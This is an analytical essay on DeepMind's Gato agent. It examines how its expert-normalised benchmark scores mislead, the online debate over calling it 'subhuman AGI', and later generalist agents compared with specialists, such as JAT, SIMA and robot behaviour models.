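BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds in which the agent follows written instructions, such as picking up an object of a certain colour. The expert demonstrations came from a hand-built program that used information players do not normally have and carried out optimal solutions. Gato's 93.2% on BabyAI is therefore close to perfect play. Its nearly identical score on DeepMind Lab means only that it was close to an agent that was playing mostly unfamiliar levels.

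With this kind of baseline, Gato can score higher if the specialist it learned from is weaker. If DeepMind had trained a specialist on each DeepMind Lab level and those specialists had earned more reward, the same play by Gato would have received a lower percentage. But Gato might also have played better, because better specialists would have given it better examples to copy. The published scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

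On the standard Atari games, each expert trained on a single game, and most became far better than people. But on seven of the 51 games, the expert scored below what Reed and colleagues call the average human. Gato could match the expert on those seven games and still play worse than the average human.

### What half of an expert's score is worth

Because random play is 0% on both the expert scale and the human scale, converting between them is simple:

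score against the human = score against the expert × the expert's own score against the human

*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the type of agent that served as the Atari expert. These results come from separate training runs, so they are not the exact scores used to calculate Gato's percentages, but they show how much the meaning of a given percentage of the expert's score can vary.

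In the space-shooting game Asteroids, random play earned 719 points, the human player 47,389 and Muesli 484,609.

- Muesli against the human: (484,609 − 719) / (47,389 − 719) = 10.4, or about 1,040%.
- Half of that: 5.2, or about 520%.

An agent that just reached Gato's 50% bar in Asteroids would score more than five times human level.

Suppose the expert in another game reaches only 80% of human level. An agent at the bar, with half the expert's score, would be at 40% of human level. Each result adds one to the count of tasks passed. The bar is even lower in Montezuma's Revenge, where Muesli earned 2,359 points and the human 4,753, so half of Muesli's score is only about a quarter of the human's.

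A superhuman performance can also count as a failure if the expert is strong enough. In Time Pilot, random play earned 3,568 points, the human 5,229 and Muesli 359,105. On a scale where random play is 0% and Muesli is 100%, the human scores less than 0.5%. An agent that beat random play by ten times the human's margin would still score under 5%, far below the threshold.

Gato did poorly on Atari compared with specialist agents but respectably compared with people. It averaged 30.9% of the expert score on the standard games, its second-lowest average for any group of tasks. Yet it equalled or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 games, including Time Pilot, and more than doubled the human score on 11.

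The number of tasks Gato passed therefore does not show how its ability compares with a human's. Readers cannot work out that comparison for most of the control tasks either, because Reed and colleagues published no human scores for them.

### Direct comparisons with specialists

Some comparisons avoid these problems because both agents have scores in the same units. For Atari, Reed and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design and size as Gato, only on the 51 standard games. It matched or beat the average human on 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. It fell short only on the seven games where the experts that supplied its training data had also scored below human level.

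This rules out imitation as the main cause of Gato's shortfall on the other 21 games. More likely, Gato fell short because it had to divide its capacity among many kinds of task and less than a tenth of its training was on these games. Reed and colleagues suggested that a larger network might close the gap. The Atari-only network is itself a generalist across 51 games, though, so the comparison shows how much performance was lost by adding other kinds of task, but not the total lost by sharing one network.

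Reed and colleagues compared Gato with two published specialists on BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI level. Gato succeeded 75% of the time, and the specialists 77% and 90%. Each specialist had trained on that level alone with a million demonstrations, while DeepMind collected 100,000 episodes per level for Gato. Gato came within two points of one specialist, which was a good result for a network that also performed hundreds of other tasks.

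BossLevel was the most favourable of Gato's three weak levels, however. Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI 1.1*, the source of the 90% figure, also listed results for the other two:

| Level | Gato | BabyAI 1.0 specialist | BabyAI 1.1 specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| BossLevel | 75% | 77% | 90.4% |
| Unlock | 74% | 98.4% | 100% |
| GoToImpUnlock | 59% | 87.2% | 84.0% |

On Unlock and GoToImpUnlock, Gato trailed both specialists by about 24 to 28 percentage points. Hui and colleagues trained each specialist only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but gaps this large are probably real. Gato still passes all three levels because its lowest score, 59%, is above the pass threshold.

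The Meta-World comparison is looser. Reed and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, on all 50 Meta-World tasks, and it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gato's 87.0%, which is a share of the expert's return and covers 45 tasks. The tasks were harder for the small network in one respect, because it lacked information from inside the physics simulator that Gato received. The small network's success suggests that a specialist in one family of tasks can be far smaller than Gato and still perform very well.

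Gato did best against a specialist when controlling a physical robot. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the test, in which a robot arm must put a red block on a blue one while a green block gets in the way. Some blocks roll, and some have sloping sides, so the robot may have to tip the lower block over before stacking. The robot has 20 seconds, and the stack must still be standing at the end.

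In the main version of the test, the robot works with five sets of blocks whose shapes were not in its training data. Gato made 200 attempts with each set and succeeded in 50.2% overall, compared with 49% for the specialist from Lee and colleagues.

| Agent | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 24.5% | 33% | 50.5% | 76.5% | 66.5% | 50.2% |
| Specialist | 23% | 39.3% | 39.3% | 77.5% | 66% | 49% |

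With 1,000 attempts per agent, chance could easily produce a difference of 1.2 points, so the result is best treated as a tie. It is still notable because Gato had to control the robot in real time. To speed it up, Reed and colleagues cut its context length to 1, which left it almost no memory of earlier moments, and had it choose all parts of an action at once. Even then, it overran the robot's 0.05-second step by about 0.01 seconds.

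The specialist was fairly simple and, like Gato, learned by copying successful episodes. Lee and colleagues also described a method that gives more weight to actions that score better than usual on a learned estimate, but Reed and colleagues did not include it in this comparison. The tie therefore shows that Gato could match a specialist that learned in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence of how Gato compares with the best robot controller available.

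Reed and colleagues reported a second stacking result, for block shapes that were in the training data. Gato averaged 75.6% and the specialist 74.6%, although the specialist was well ahead on the first set of blocks (75.6% to 58%) and Gato on the fifth (95.1% to 78.3%). This result came from an earlier version of Gato, a separate network from the one that performed the 450 tasks. The earlier version processed images differently and was trained on extra stacking data.

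## The argument over whether Gato was subhuman AGI

DeepMind called Gato a generalist agent, but some readers called it AGI. In May 2022, users of LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed advanced AI and its dangers, talked about the paper in a thread called *A Generalist Agent: New DeepMind Publication*. A user, Yitz, quoted the figure of over 450 out of 604 tasks and asked whether it would be fair to call Gato AGI, "albeit not superintelligent yet". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI."

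Other users compared Gato with the forum glossary's description of AGI as a machine that can behave intelligently over many domains. Narrow AI, according to the glossary, lacks the flexible learning ability needed to tackle entirely new domains. One user thought Gato could behave intelligently over many domains but was unsure whether it had this learning ability. Another preferred to call it "proto-AGI" because it learned new tasks only from labelled examples. Most of the later argument was about whether Gato could learn anything new.

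### Udell's two definitions

David Udell, another LessWrong user, saw the exchange and read the paper to check Kokotajlo's answer. He wrote up his conclusions in a hurry at a workshop on AI forecasting and said he had low confidence in them. The label mattered to him because a ten-year forecast should look different if a weak form of AGI already exists.

Udell concluded that Gato was subhuman AGI. It was about a hundredth the size of the language model GPT-3, and DeepMind had kept it small only so that it could control a robot in real time. Its design was close to an ordinary language model's and had been optimised little for its new purpose, so he expected that a purpose-built system could do much better. He was most impressed that Gato caught up with an expert at stacking blocks after extra training on only ten episodes.

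He defined "subhuman AGI" in two ways. In the main text, he used other AI models as the standard, and Gato qualifies because it does reasonably well compared with them. In a footnote, he defined the term as an AI that performs a wide range of tasks "at levels only modestly below typical human performance".

The 450 passes compare Gato with other programs, so the evidence bears only on the definition in the main text. Reed and colleagues compared Gato with people only on the standard Atari games, and it scored below the average human on most of them. Its replies in conversation, which readers can easily compare with a typical person's, were often poor.

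When the expert is a program, scoring below it is also no reason to call Gato "subhuman". On some Atari games, Gato beat the average human but scored well below the expert program. "Sub-specialist" would describe the count of 450 tasks more accurately.

Udell did not think Gato was close to human ability overall. He wrote that it shared the basic limits of GPT-3, whose output mixed competent passages with absurd mistakes. He expected even a much larger Gato to fail at controlling a humanoid robot on arbitrary tasks in unfamiliar places. Ordinary people do such tasks every day, so this prediction seems to conflict with his footnote.

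### Whether an imitator can plan

In the original thread, one commenter objected to the label because Gato could not plan. It could not take a new task, simulate different actions, and use the results to extend its abilities. It only copied what experts had done. Someone replied that Atari games and block stacking require some planning, but the commenter pointed out that Gato had trained on recordings of both.

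Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that a network trained only to predict the next step might learn to plan as a by-product. He also rejected the idea that a network stops learning once its weights are fixed. A language model, for instance, can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt and apply it.

The commenter accepted that a network like Gato could learn to plan this way, but expected it to be very inefficient, like a person who has to calculate how something will behave because they have no intuition for it. The commenter thought other methods would probably reach AGI first, such as Dreamer, a family of methods that train an agent inside a learned model of its surroundings.

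The paper gives Gwern's first argument limited support. Gato reached 68% of the expert's score on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and cannot undo some moves. Reed and colleagues say players must plan ahead to succeed, so Gato could reproduce much of the play that normally requires planning. But it had trained on Sokoban recordings, so the score does not show whether it looked ahead or had learned which moves usually follow similar positions.

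Gato's training also made it an awkward example for this argument. Gwern meant a network that learns to predict its surroundings as well as its own actions, so that someone could use it to predict the results of an action. He was unsure whether Gato was such a network. Gato was not trained to predict images, so it could not generate future game screens or camera views for comparing plans. It may still have learned something internally about what would happen next.

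Gwern's point about fixed weights was correct for transformers in general, but it had not been shown to hold for Gato. In early tests on new environments, Reed and colleagues found that Gato did not do significantly better with a demonstration in its prompt than without one. They attributed this to Gato's short context.

The two sides also disagreed about whether an imitator can surpass its examples. The commenter thought it could not surpass them by much, and predicted that if a larger Gato became generally capable, most of the intelligence would come from the people and programs that supplied its demonstrations. Gwern argued in a separate discussion that an imitator can avoid its expert's occasional mistakes and combine the strengths of several experts, such as one chess player's openings and another's endgames. From the paper's chart, he estimated that Gato matched or beat the expert on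 about a third of the tasks.

Most of those tasks were in DeepMind Lab, where the expert played mostly unfamiliar levels and Gato learned only from its better episodes. This supports Gwern's general point that an imitator can beat the average performance of the agent it copies, but it is weak evidence that Gato could surpass a well-trained specialist.

One participant suspected the critics of changing their standard. The commenter denied it, saying that Dreamer had suggested these requirements before Gato appeared. The participants in the thread had not agreed on a definition beforehand, so neither side could show that the other had changed its standard.

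### Whether Gato was more than a store of skills

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner, replied to Udell with a different objection. Gato was a successful case of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others. Nostalgebraist saw no sign that Gato did anything more, and compared it to a cloud drive holding all the expert programs, with a small script to pick which one to run.

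On this view, prompting Gato is like choosing a file from the drive. For a new task, a person has to collect examples and fine-tune the network, or train it further, on them. The person could do the same with a program from the drive. Nostalgebraist thought that even a weak AGI would know how to do this for itself, and so considered Gato no more of an "agent" than the drive.

Kokotajlo agreed that Gato was about what he would have expected from earlier progress. But he thought it mattered that one network had all the skills, because he expected training on some tasks to improve performance on others (positive transfer) as such networks grew and learned more tasks. He would have been surprised to see much positive transfer in a network as small as Gato, trained on so few tasks.

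Nostalgebraist replied that almost everything in machine learning improves with scale, so the question was whether anyone would ever have a reason to prefer Gato's method. DeepMind had to train the experts before it could train Gato. For a new task, a practitioner could fine-tune the expert from the most similar task, which would skip the compute-intensive step of training Gato and usually involve a smaller network.

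Gwern answered that the experts are often unavailable. They might be people, or search programs too slow to use in practice. A company might refuse to share its programs, or might have deleted them and kept only the recordings. Some experts work only in a simulation that gives them extra information, as Gato's BabyAI expert did. In such cases the original experts could not replace Gato, but this does not show that Gato's breadth helped it learn.

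Oliver Sourbut, in *Gato's Generalisation*, reached a conclusion similar to nostalgebraist's, although he wrote as a devil's advocate. He called Gato "multi-purpose" rather than general. He noted that DQN had learned Atari games with networks of little more than a million parameters each, compared with Gato's 1.2 billion. Separate networks of that size for all 51 standard games would together have less than a tenth as many parameters as Gato. So Gato was large enough, in principle, to store many skills without learning anything they had in common.

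Inputs from different domains have recognisably different formats, and Sourbut guessed that Gato's network identifies the domain early on and then handles each one mostly separately. He proposed testing this by checking how easily a simple program could identify the task from the network's internal activity.

Reed and colleagues had already published a related analysis. They took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, averaged the activity halfway through the network, and plotted the results in two dimensions. Episodes of the same task formed clusters, and clusters from the same domain lay close together. This shows that the network represents which task it is doing, which fits Sourbut's guess, but a network that shared skills between related tasks could produce the same clusters.

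Training Gato on many tasks at once was more of an achievement than the storage comparison suggests. Gwern recalled that, a few years earlier, training one network on several Atari games at once had worked badly, and researchers had needed special techniques to reach even mediocre play. DeepMind trained Gato on hundreds of varied tasks without such techniques. Gato played Atari worse than a network of the same size trained only on Atari, which suggests that the tasks still competed for space, but training on them together did not ruin its performance.

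### What happened on tasks Gato had not seen

Reed and colleagues tested transfer directly by leaving four tasks out of the training data:

- swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, from the Control Suite
- an assembly task for a simulated robot arm, from Meta-World
- collecting apples in the right order, from DeepMind Lab
- Boxing, an Atari game.

Because the context was too short for a useful demonstration, they fine-tuned the network on each task instead. To save computing power, they used networks with 364 million parameters, less than a third of Gato's size, and compared four starting points:

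1. training on all of Gato's data
2. training only on data from the same domain as the new task
3. training only on text and images
4. no earlier training, so the network began with random weights.

Reed and colleagues then trained each network on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. They drew the demonstrations at random from the expert's 2,000 best episodes, and repeated the draw three times to reduce the effect of a lucky choice. If breadth helps, a network first trained on everything should do better than one first trained only on the new task's domain.

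| New task | Best starting point | Training only on text and images, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | All data | No benefit |
| Assembly | All data, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| Collecting apples | DeepMind Lab data were enough | Better |
| Boxing | No earlier training | Apparently worse |

The pole and assembly tasks are evidence of transfer across domains, because the network trained on all the data beat the one trained only on data from the same domain. The gain probably came from other control tasks, since training on text and images did not help with the pole and made assembly worse. Neither task required the network to process images.

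In the apple task, the network trained only on DeepMind Lab already came close to the maximum reward of 19, so other data could hardly improve the result. Training on text and images did help compared with starting from an untrained network. Reed and colleagues suggested this was because the network had learned to interpret natural-looking images like DeepMind Lab's scenes.

Boxing gave the least encouraging result. A network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, including the one pretrained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues thought the game looked too different from the rest of the data for pretraining to help. They cited earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in visuals, controls and strategy.

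Nostalgebraist described the paper's transfer results as mostly or entirely negative, which is a little harsh given the results on the pole and assembly tasks. Sourbut's summary is more accurate. He said fine-tuning was fast when the earlier training included closely related tasks and slow when it did not, and that unrelated training could hurt performance. He also objected that four tasks, only one of them an Atari game, were too few to support a claim of general ability. The results cannot show how often transfer would occur across hundreds of new tasks, or whether the full-sized Gato would have done better.

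The scores are somewhat generous. Reed and colleagues tested each network every 100 training steps, smoothed the results, and reported the highest value. They scored all four starting points the same way, so the comparison between them is fairer than the absolute scores.

### The robot experiments

Udell's strongest evidence came from block stacking. In the version he cited, the robot must stack shapes absent from Gato's original training. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned the full-sized Gato on demonstrations with those shapes. After ten episodes it matched the expert in simulation and on the physical robot. It outperformed the expert after 100 or 1,000 episodes, and did slightly worse again after 5,000.

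Nostalgebraist pointed out that this "expert" had trained only on the other shapes, whereas the fine-tuned Gato had practised with the test shapes. The expert's score was a baseline that any fine-tuned system should try to beat, so passing it did not show that Gato had caught up with the best available specialist. As an upper bound, Reed and colleagues included an agent that had learned from 35,000 episodes with the test shapes, which was a more demanding comparison.

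They also tested whether Gato's wide training explained the quick learning, again with 364-million-parameter networks in simulation. On this task, wide training hurt performance more than it helped. A network trained only on block stacking did best overall, matching the upper bound after one episode of fine-tuning and beating it with more. A network trained only on the Control Suite also beat the one trained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after a large amount of it.

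In simulation, larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations, and the 79-million-parameter version did clearly worse than the others. One exception was that the 364-million-parameter version's performance fell after training on a single episode. These results partly support Kokotajlo, since larger networks made better use of what they had learned, but the results don't show that the useful knowledge came from distant tasks such as Atari games.

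Gato's most impressive adaptation was to a changed goal. In all the stacking data from its original training, the robot put the red block on the blue one. Reed and colleagues then gave it the task of putting the blue block on the green one, with new shapes. People controlled the robot by hand to record 500 demonstrations of this task, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. Adding some simulated demonstrations improved the results further.

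After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts. A network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. This network usually moved towards the blue block and occasionally placed it on the green one, but almost never produced a stable stack.

A gap that large cannot be due to chance, and it shows that Gato's earlier training was very useful. But the comparison was with a network that had no earlier training. Comparing Gato with a specialist that had already learned to stack red on blue would have been a better test of breadth, because that specialist would also have known how to grip and balance blocks. Reed and colleagues did not report that comparison for the new goal.

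*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, also concluded that Gato did not yet benefit fully from its shared framework, but might with more scaling and a better formulation of the problem. Stronger results came later. For example, an agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) outperformed or closely matched some specialists.

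### Was only scale missing?

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of the paper's senior authors, brought the argument to a wider public. Tristan Greene had compared Gato to a games console in an opinion article for the technology site The Next Web, arguing that a console that can store 600 different games is not the same as one game that people can play in 600 ways. Greene saw Gato as a bundle of narrow models and found nothing in the paper to suggest progress towards AGI.

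De Freitas replied on Twitter on 14 May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprinted the thread. De Freitas wrote that the remaining challenges included making models bigger, safer and more efficient, improving their memory, and giving them more kinds of input and innovative data. He wrote that solving these challenges would deliver AGI, and that philosophy about symbols was not needed.

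The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had long argued that AI needs explicit methods for manipulating symbols, such as words or logical terms, according to rules. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he answered that larger models still made mistakes that revealed a lack of understanding. The image generator DALL-E 2, for example, could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue one. He thought such errors called for ideas from the study of human thought, and that success on some problems did not guarantee that the same strategy would solve the rest.

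Opinion within DeepMind was divided. Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist there, accepted that scaling might be enough but saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind*.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded with a list of points that the blog post *Human Level AI* (2022) reproduces. He thought scaling was necessary but insufficient, because researchers were still missing an unknown number of fundamental concepts. He also rejected the term AGI, arguing that even humans are specialised. On that view, "subhuman AGI" would be a poor label regardless of what Gato could do.

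Gato's results partly supported de Freitas. Reed and colleagues trained networks of three sizes and found that average performance rose with each increase. But they measured this on tasks from the training data, so the trend is evidence that a larger Gato would be better at tasks it had practised, but not that it would learn unfamiliar ones by itself, which Greene and Shanahan doubted. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* accepted that Gato had confirmed DeepMind's hypothesis that one agent could do many tasks and adapt to still more with little extra data. Given the Boxing result, this was too generous about Gato's ability to adapt.

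Some news reports went much further than de Freitas had. The headline of *‘The Game is Over’* (Cuthbertson, 2022) presented de Freitas's tweet, which he had labelled as his own opinion, as a statement by DeepMind that it was on the verge of human-level AI. B&T's *The Robo-pocalypse Is Upon Us* reported that Gato could perform over 600 tasks as well as an ordinary person. This claim compared Gato with people instead of specialist programs, raised the threshold from half of the expert's score to an equal score, and assumed that Gato had met it on every task.

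The dispute about scale was still going more than three and a half years after Gato, when Marcus, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, claimed vindication for his view that simply scaling up language models would not achieve general intelligence. De Freitas had made a broader claim. His list of scaling problems included memory and new kinds of data, so many later advances can count as scaling under his use of the word, but far fewer would if it meant only making models larger.

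### What the label got right and what it assumed

Kokotajlo's phrase correctly distinguished breadth from skill. Gato could do many kinds of tasks, so "narrow AI" would have been a poor description, but it was not especially good at most of them. DeepMind researchers later introduced a category called "Emerging AGI" that included systems of this kind.

The breadth-first argument continued after Gato. In January 2026, the writer Robin Sloan announced that AGI had arrived (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan emphasised the word "general" and contrasted language models with earlier landmark systems, each built for a particular purpose. But the argument is stronger for a language model that can attempt almost any written request than for Gato, whose control skills came from a fixed list of tasks.

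Calling Gato AGI assumes that a system with enough practised skills is general. Some definitions allow this, including the first sentence of LessWrong's glossary. Goertzel and Pennachin's early definition does not, because it requires a system to learn to solve problems that were unknown when its makers built it. Gato could acquire new skills through fine-tuning, but people had to choose the task, supply the demonstrations and run the training. Voss's wider definition extends to the flexibility of a dog, but it also includes learning, and a dog, though far less capable than a human, can learn a new trick without anyone retraining its brain.

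Calling Gato subhuman AGI also assumes that a large number of tasks means a wide range of abilities. One user in the LessWrong thread suggested a measure that would be higher when the tasks were more complex and varied and the system had less relevant experience. Another version of the same simulated body with slightly stiffer joints would barely raise that measure, although it counts as a full task in Gato's total of 604.

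Another user proposed a simple test in which Gato would stack some objects and write a poem about them. Gato had trained on both stacking and text, so the test was meant to show how much retraining it would need to combine them. Reed and colleagues did not report a test of this kind.

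## Later generalist agents compared with specialists

After 2022, generalist agents caught up with specialists mainly on tasks where the specialists had little data to learn from. Agents trained on many tasks were better at following instructions in 3D games and handling objects with a robot than agents trained on one task. In Atari games and chess, where a specialist can practise almost without limit, specialists kept a large lead.

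Transfer between tasks appeared, as Kokotajlo had predicted in 2022. In robot control, it grew with the amount and variety of training data. Transfer is clearest between tasks that share controls and basic skills, such as finding an object and picking it up.

### JAT, an open version of Gato

Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) repeated Gato's approach with public data in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*. Their agent, JAT, learned by imitating an expert on each task, as Gato did. It has about a sixth as many parameters as Gato and took about nine days to train on eight graphics processors. They released JAT with its training data and the expert agents it imitated.

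JAT's scale also sets random play at 0%, but its 100% is the expert's average score over all recorded episodes, whereas Gato's was the expert's best sustained performance. The table gives JAT's results for three groups of tasks. The last column applies Gato's 50% threshold to individual task scores.

| Group | Tasks | Mean | Interquartile mean | Tasks at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 31.1% | 14.1% | 12 |
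| BabyAI | 39 | 86.2% | 99.0% | 37 |
| Meta-World | 50 | 62.8% | 65.5% | 30 |

In a fourth group, which involves moving simulated bodies, JAT averaged 73.6%.

JAT's mean Atari score is almost identical to Gato's 30.9%, but each agent was scored against its own experts, and Gallouédec and colleagues advised great caution in comparing the two. Some of JAT's experts were poor. In Pitfall!, random play averaged −229.4 points, the expert −1.4 and JAT −6.7, so JAT's normalised score is 98% even though its average was below zero. In Bowling, the expert did worse than random play, which makes a normalised score meaningless.

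The results do not show whether training on many tasks helped JAT, because Gallouédec and colleagues did not train the same network on single tasks for comparison. JAT reached 90% on BabyAI after only 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps. The researchers suspected that training on some of the similar tasks had helped JAT learn the others, but said they had no proof. They also knew of no work that had demonstrated generalisation from one domain to another.

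Unlike Gato, JAT learned to predict its next observation as well as its next action. One experiment with JAT bears on the earlier argument about whether an imitator should also learn to predict its surroundings. In a trial on six tasks, giving a small weight in training to predicting observations raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1%, but a much larger weight made the agent worse.

### How a better specialist lowers a generalist's score

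In the Atari game Asterix, random play scored 210 points, JAT scored 800, and JAT's expert scored 3,699.6. Gallouédec and colleagues noted that a stronger specialist, R2D2, had scored 999,153.3.

- Against JAT's expert: (800 − 210) / (3,699.6 − 210) = 0.17, or 17%.
- Against R2D2: (800 − 210) / (999,153.3 − 210) = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

JAT's play is the same in both lines. The score needed to reach the 50% threshold rises from about 1,955 points to almost 500,000.

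Specialists have continued to improve since Gato. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reported that the program Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at the board game Stratego by 15 games to one, with four draws. DeepMind had introduced a Stratego program, DeepNash, in 2022.

Better software can make a specialist stronger without better hardware. According to GRYOnline.pl's *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena*, an Anthropic researcher ran a modern chess program on a computer from 1995, and it beat an older program running on a present-day PC. A tester can keep scores comparable over time by always using the same version of a specialist, but a score of 100% will then gradually fall below the best available play.

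### SIMA and specialists trained on one game

DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent) takes a game's screen image and a written instruction as input and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja et al., 2024) reports tests of SIMA on 1,485 tasks, including turning left, collecting carbon and cutting a potato, in four commercial games and three research environments. SIMA learned from recordings of people playing, mainly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

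Abi Raad and colleagues also trained a specialist for each environment, using the same design but only recordings from that environment. With each specialist's performance set to 100%, SIMA averaged 167%. It beat the specialist in all seven environments, by margins unlikely to be due to chance.

This is stronger evidence of transfer than Gato provided. Each specialist had the same recordings of its own game as SIMA, so the main difference was that SIMA had also learned from other games. The specialists also had enough training time. All but the Goat Simulator 3 specialist trained for as many steps as SIMA, and for that one Abi Raad and colleagues chose the stopping point that gave the best result.

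The 167% compares SIMA with specialists that only imitated a limited set of recordings, so it does not show that SIMA would beat the best specialist anyone could build. Programs like Agent57 practise for billions of frames and learn from reward. A specialist with as much data on one game as SIMA had on all of them would also have been harder to beat, but Abi Raad and colleagues did not include one. The percentage also does not show how often SIMA succeeded, because success rates of 16.7% against a specialist's 10% and 83.5% against a specialist's 50% would both give 167%.

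On a separate set of tasks in the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, experienced human players still did much better than SIMA, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 34%. The judges were strict and failed any attempt that included an irrelevant action before the task was completed.

Abi Raad and colleagues tested transfer to unfamiliar games by training more agents, each on all but one of the environments. The agent that had never trained on Goat Simulator 3 did about as well there as the specialist. It was better at skills common to many games, while the specialist was better at actions specific to that game. The specialist was easier to match because it had relatively little training data.

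Agents also transferred especially well to WorldLab, a research environment, but it was fairly similar to what they had practised. It runs on the same underlying software as the other research environments, and many of its tasks test general skills such as recognising an object's colour. Its specialist may also have been weak, because some of the recordings came from older versions of the environment with different physics.

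### SIMA 2 and unfamiliar games

SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, is a small version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, trained on gameplay and then improved with reinforcement learning (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025). *SIMA 2* compares it mainly with SIMA, human players and ordinary Gemini models, not with single-game specialists, so the results do not update the 167% figure.

In the environments it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to experienced players. Without gameplay training, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, so knowledge from text and images was not enough to control a game.

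Training on text did help SIMA 2 once it had learned the controls. Its gameplay training was in English, yet it could follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Gato had shown no comparable benefit from text on its control tasks, apart from some help in DeepMind Lab. However, the evidence for SIMA 2 is a set of demonstrations, and Bolton and colleagues gave no success rates by language.

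SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points on each of two games left out of training. One was ASKA, in which players build a Viking village. The other was Minecraft, where SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA.

Both games resemble the training games, as Bolton and colleagues acknowledged. Players explore an open world, gather resources, fight enemies and make things, much as they do in Valheim, one of the training games. Minecraft is also so popular that Gemini was probably trained on a great deal of text about it. ASKA was a better test in this respect because it had been available only since June 2024.

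In a test further from its training, a person guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool. SIMA 2 also navigated photorealistic scenes generated by another AI model, Genie 3. These demonstrations had no success rate, so they show that some transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

The human baseline for the unfamiliar games was low. People who had played other video games but not these succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. Bolton and colleagues counted only first attempts, because players learned a game's basic rules and layout within two or three tasks. Players with an hour of practice would have been much harder for an agent with fixed weights to match.

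SIMA 2 could also improve through practice. One Gemini model set tasks in ASKA, another scored the attempts, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, it first passed fewer than a quarter and eventually passed them all, with an average score above the human reference. This partly answers the objection that Gato could not learn a new task without human demonstrations, although people still designed the training process and the scores came from Gemini. In Genie 3, practice in city scenes improved performance on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, which is evidence that skills transfer between places that look very different.

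Learning to play games weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. It scored lower than the Gemini model it started from, by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on a mathematics test and 19.5% on a science test. Bolton and colleagues called this a minor regression, which understates the losses in mathematics and science. The decline is a case of negative transfer, even though the same system benefited from learning language first.

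### Robot generalists and single-task policies

The Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison on robots. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), it trained one network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from over 500 of its own tasks and from public datasets. For each test task, it also trained a single-task policy, a network that learned to control the robot from that task's demonstrations alone. The people running the physical robots did not know which network was in control. Each network made 50 attempts per task on the physical robots and usually 200 in simulation.

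On tasks from its training data, the generalist was statistically indistinguishable from the specialists in simulation and did worse than them on physical robots under normal conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks, it was clearly better on three and clearly worse on four. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have lowered the generalist's scores.

The generalist was more useful as a starting point for fine-tuning on a single task, after which it outperformed the single-task policy overall. It was clearly better on three of the 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and on ten when the team changed the conditions. Broad training therefore mainly made the robot less sensitive to change. The experiment shows that learning transferred from other tasks, but because each fine-tuned network is a specialist again, it does not show that one set of weights could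 replace all the specialists.

The transfer extended to new and longer tasks. When a physical robot had to set a breakfast table, the single-task policy never succeeded, while a fine-tuned network given 15% of the demonstrations made significantly more progress. In simulation, fine-tuning performed similarly to training from scratch while using less than 30% as much data.

The team also varied the network's training before fine-tuning. With only 15% of the demonstrations for each new task, performance rose steadily as the earlier training covered more tasks, and adding the public data raised it further. This is close to what Kokotajlo had predicted, although all the training data came from robots handling objects, not from fields as different as Atari and captioning.

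Fine-tuning did not always improve performance. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned network succeeded on 33.5% of attempts, well below the single-task policy's rate. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position.

A later comparison was less favourable to generalists. *DexJoCo* (2026) tested robot hands on 11 simulated tasks, with 100 human demonstrations per task. The pretrained generalist π0.5 had the highest overall success rate, but a much smaller network trained from scratch did about as well, and another specialist method beat every other network by a wide margin on two tasks.

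### Language models against chess programs

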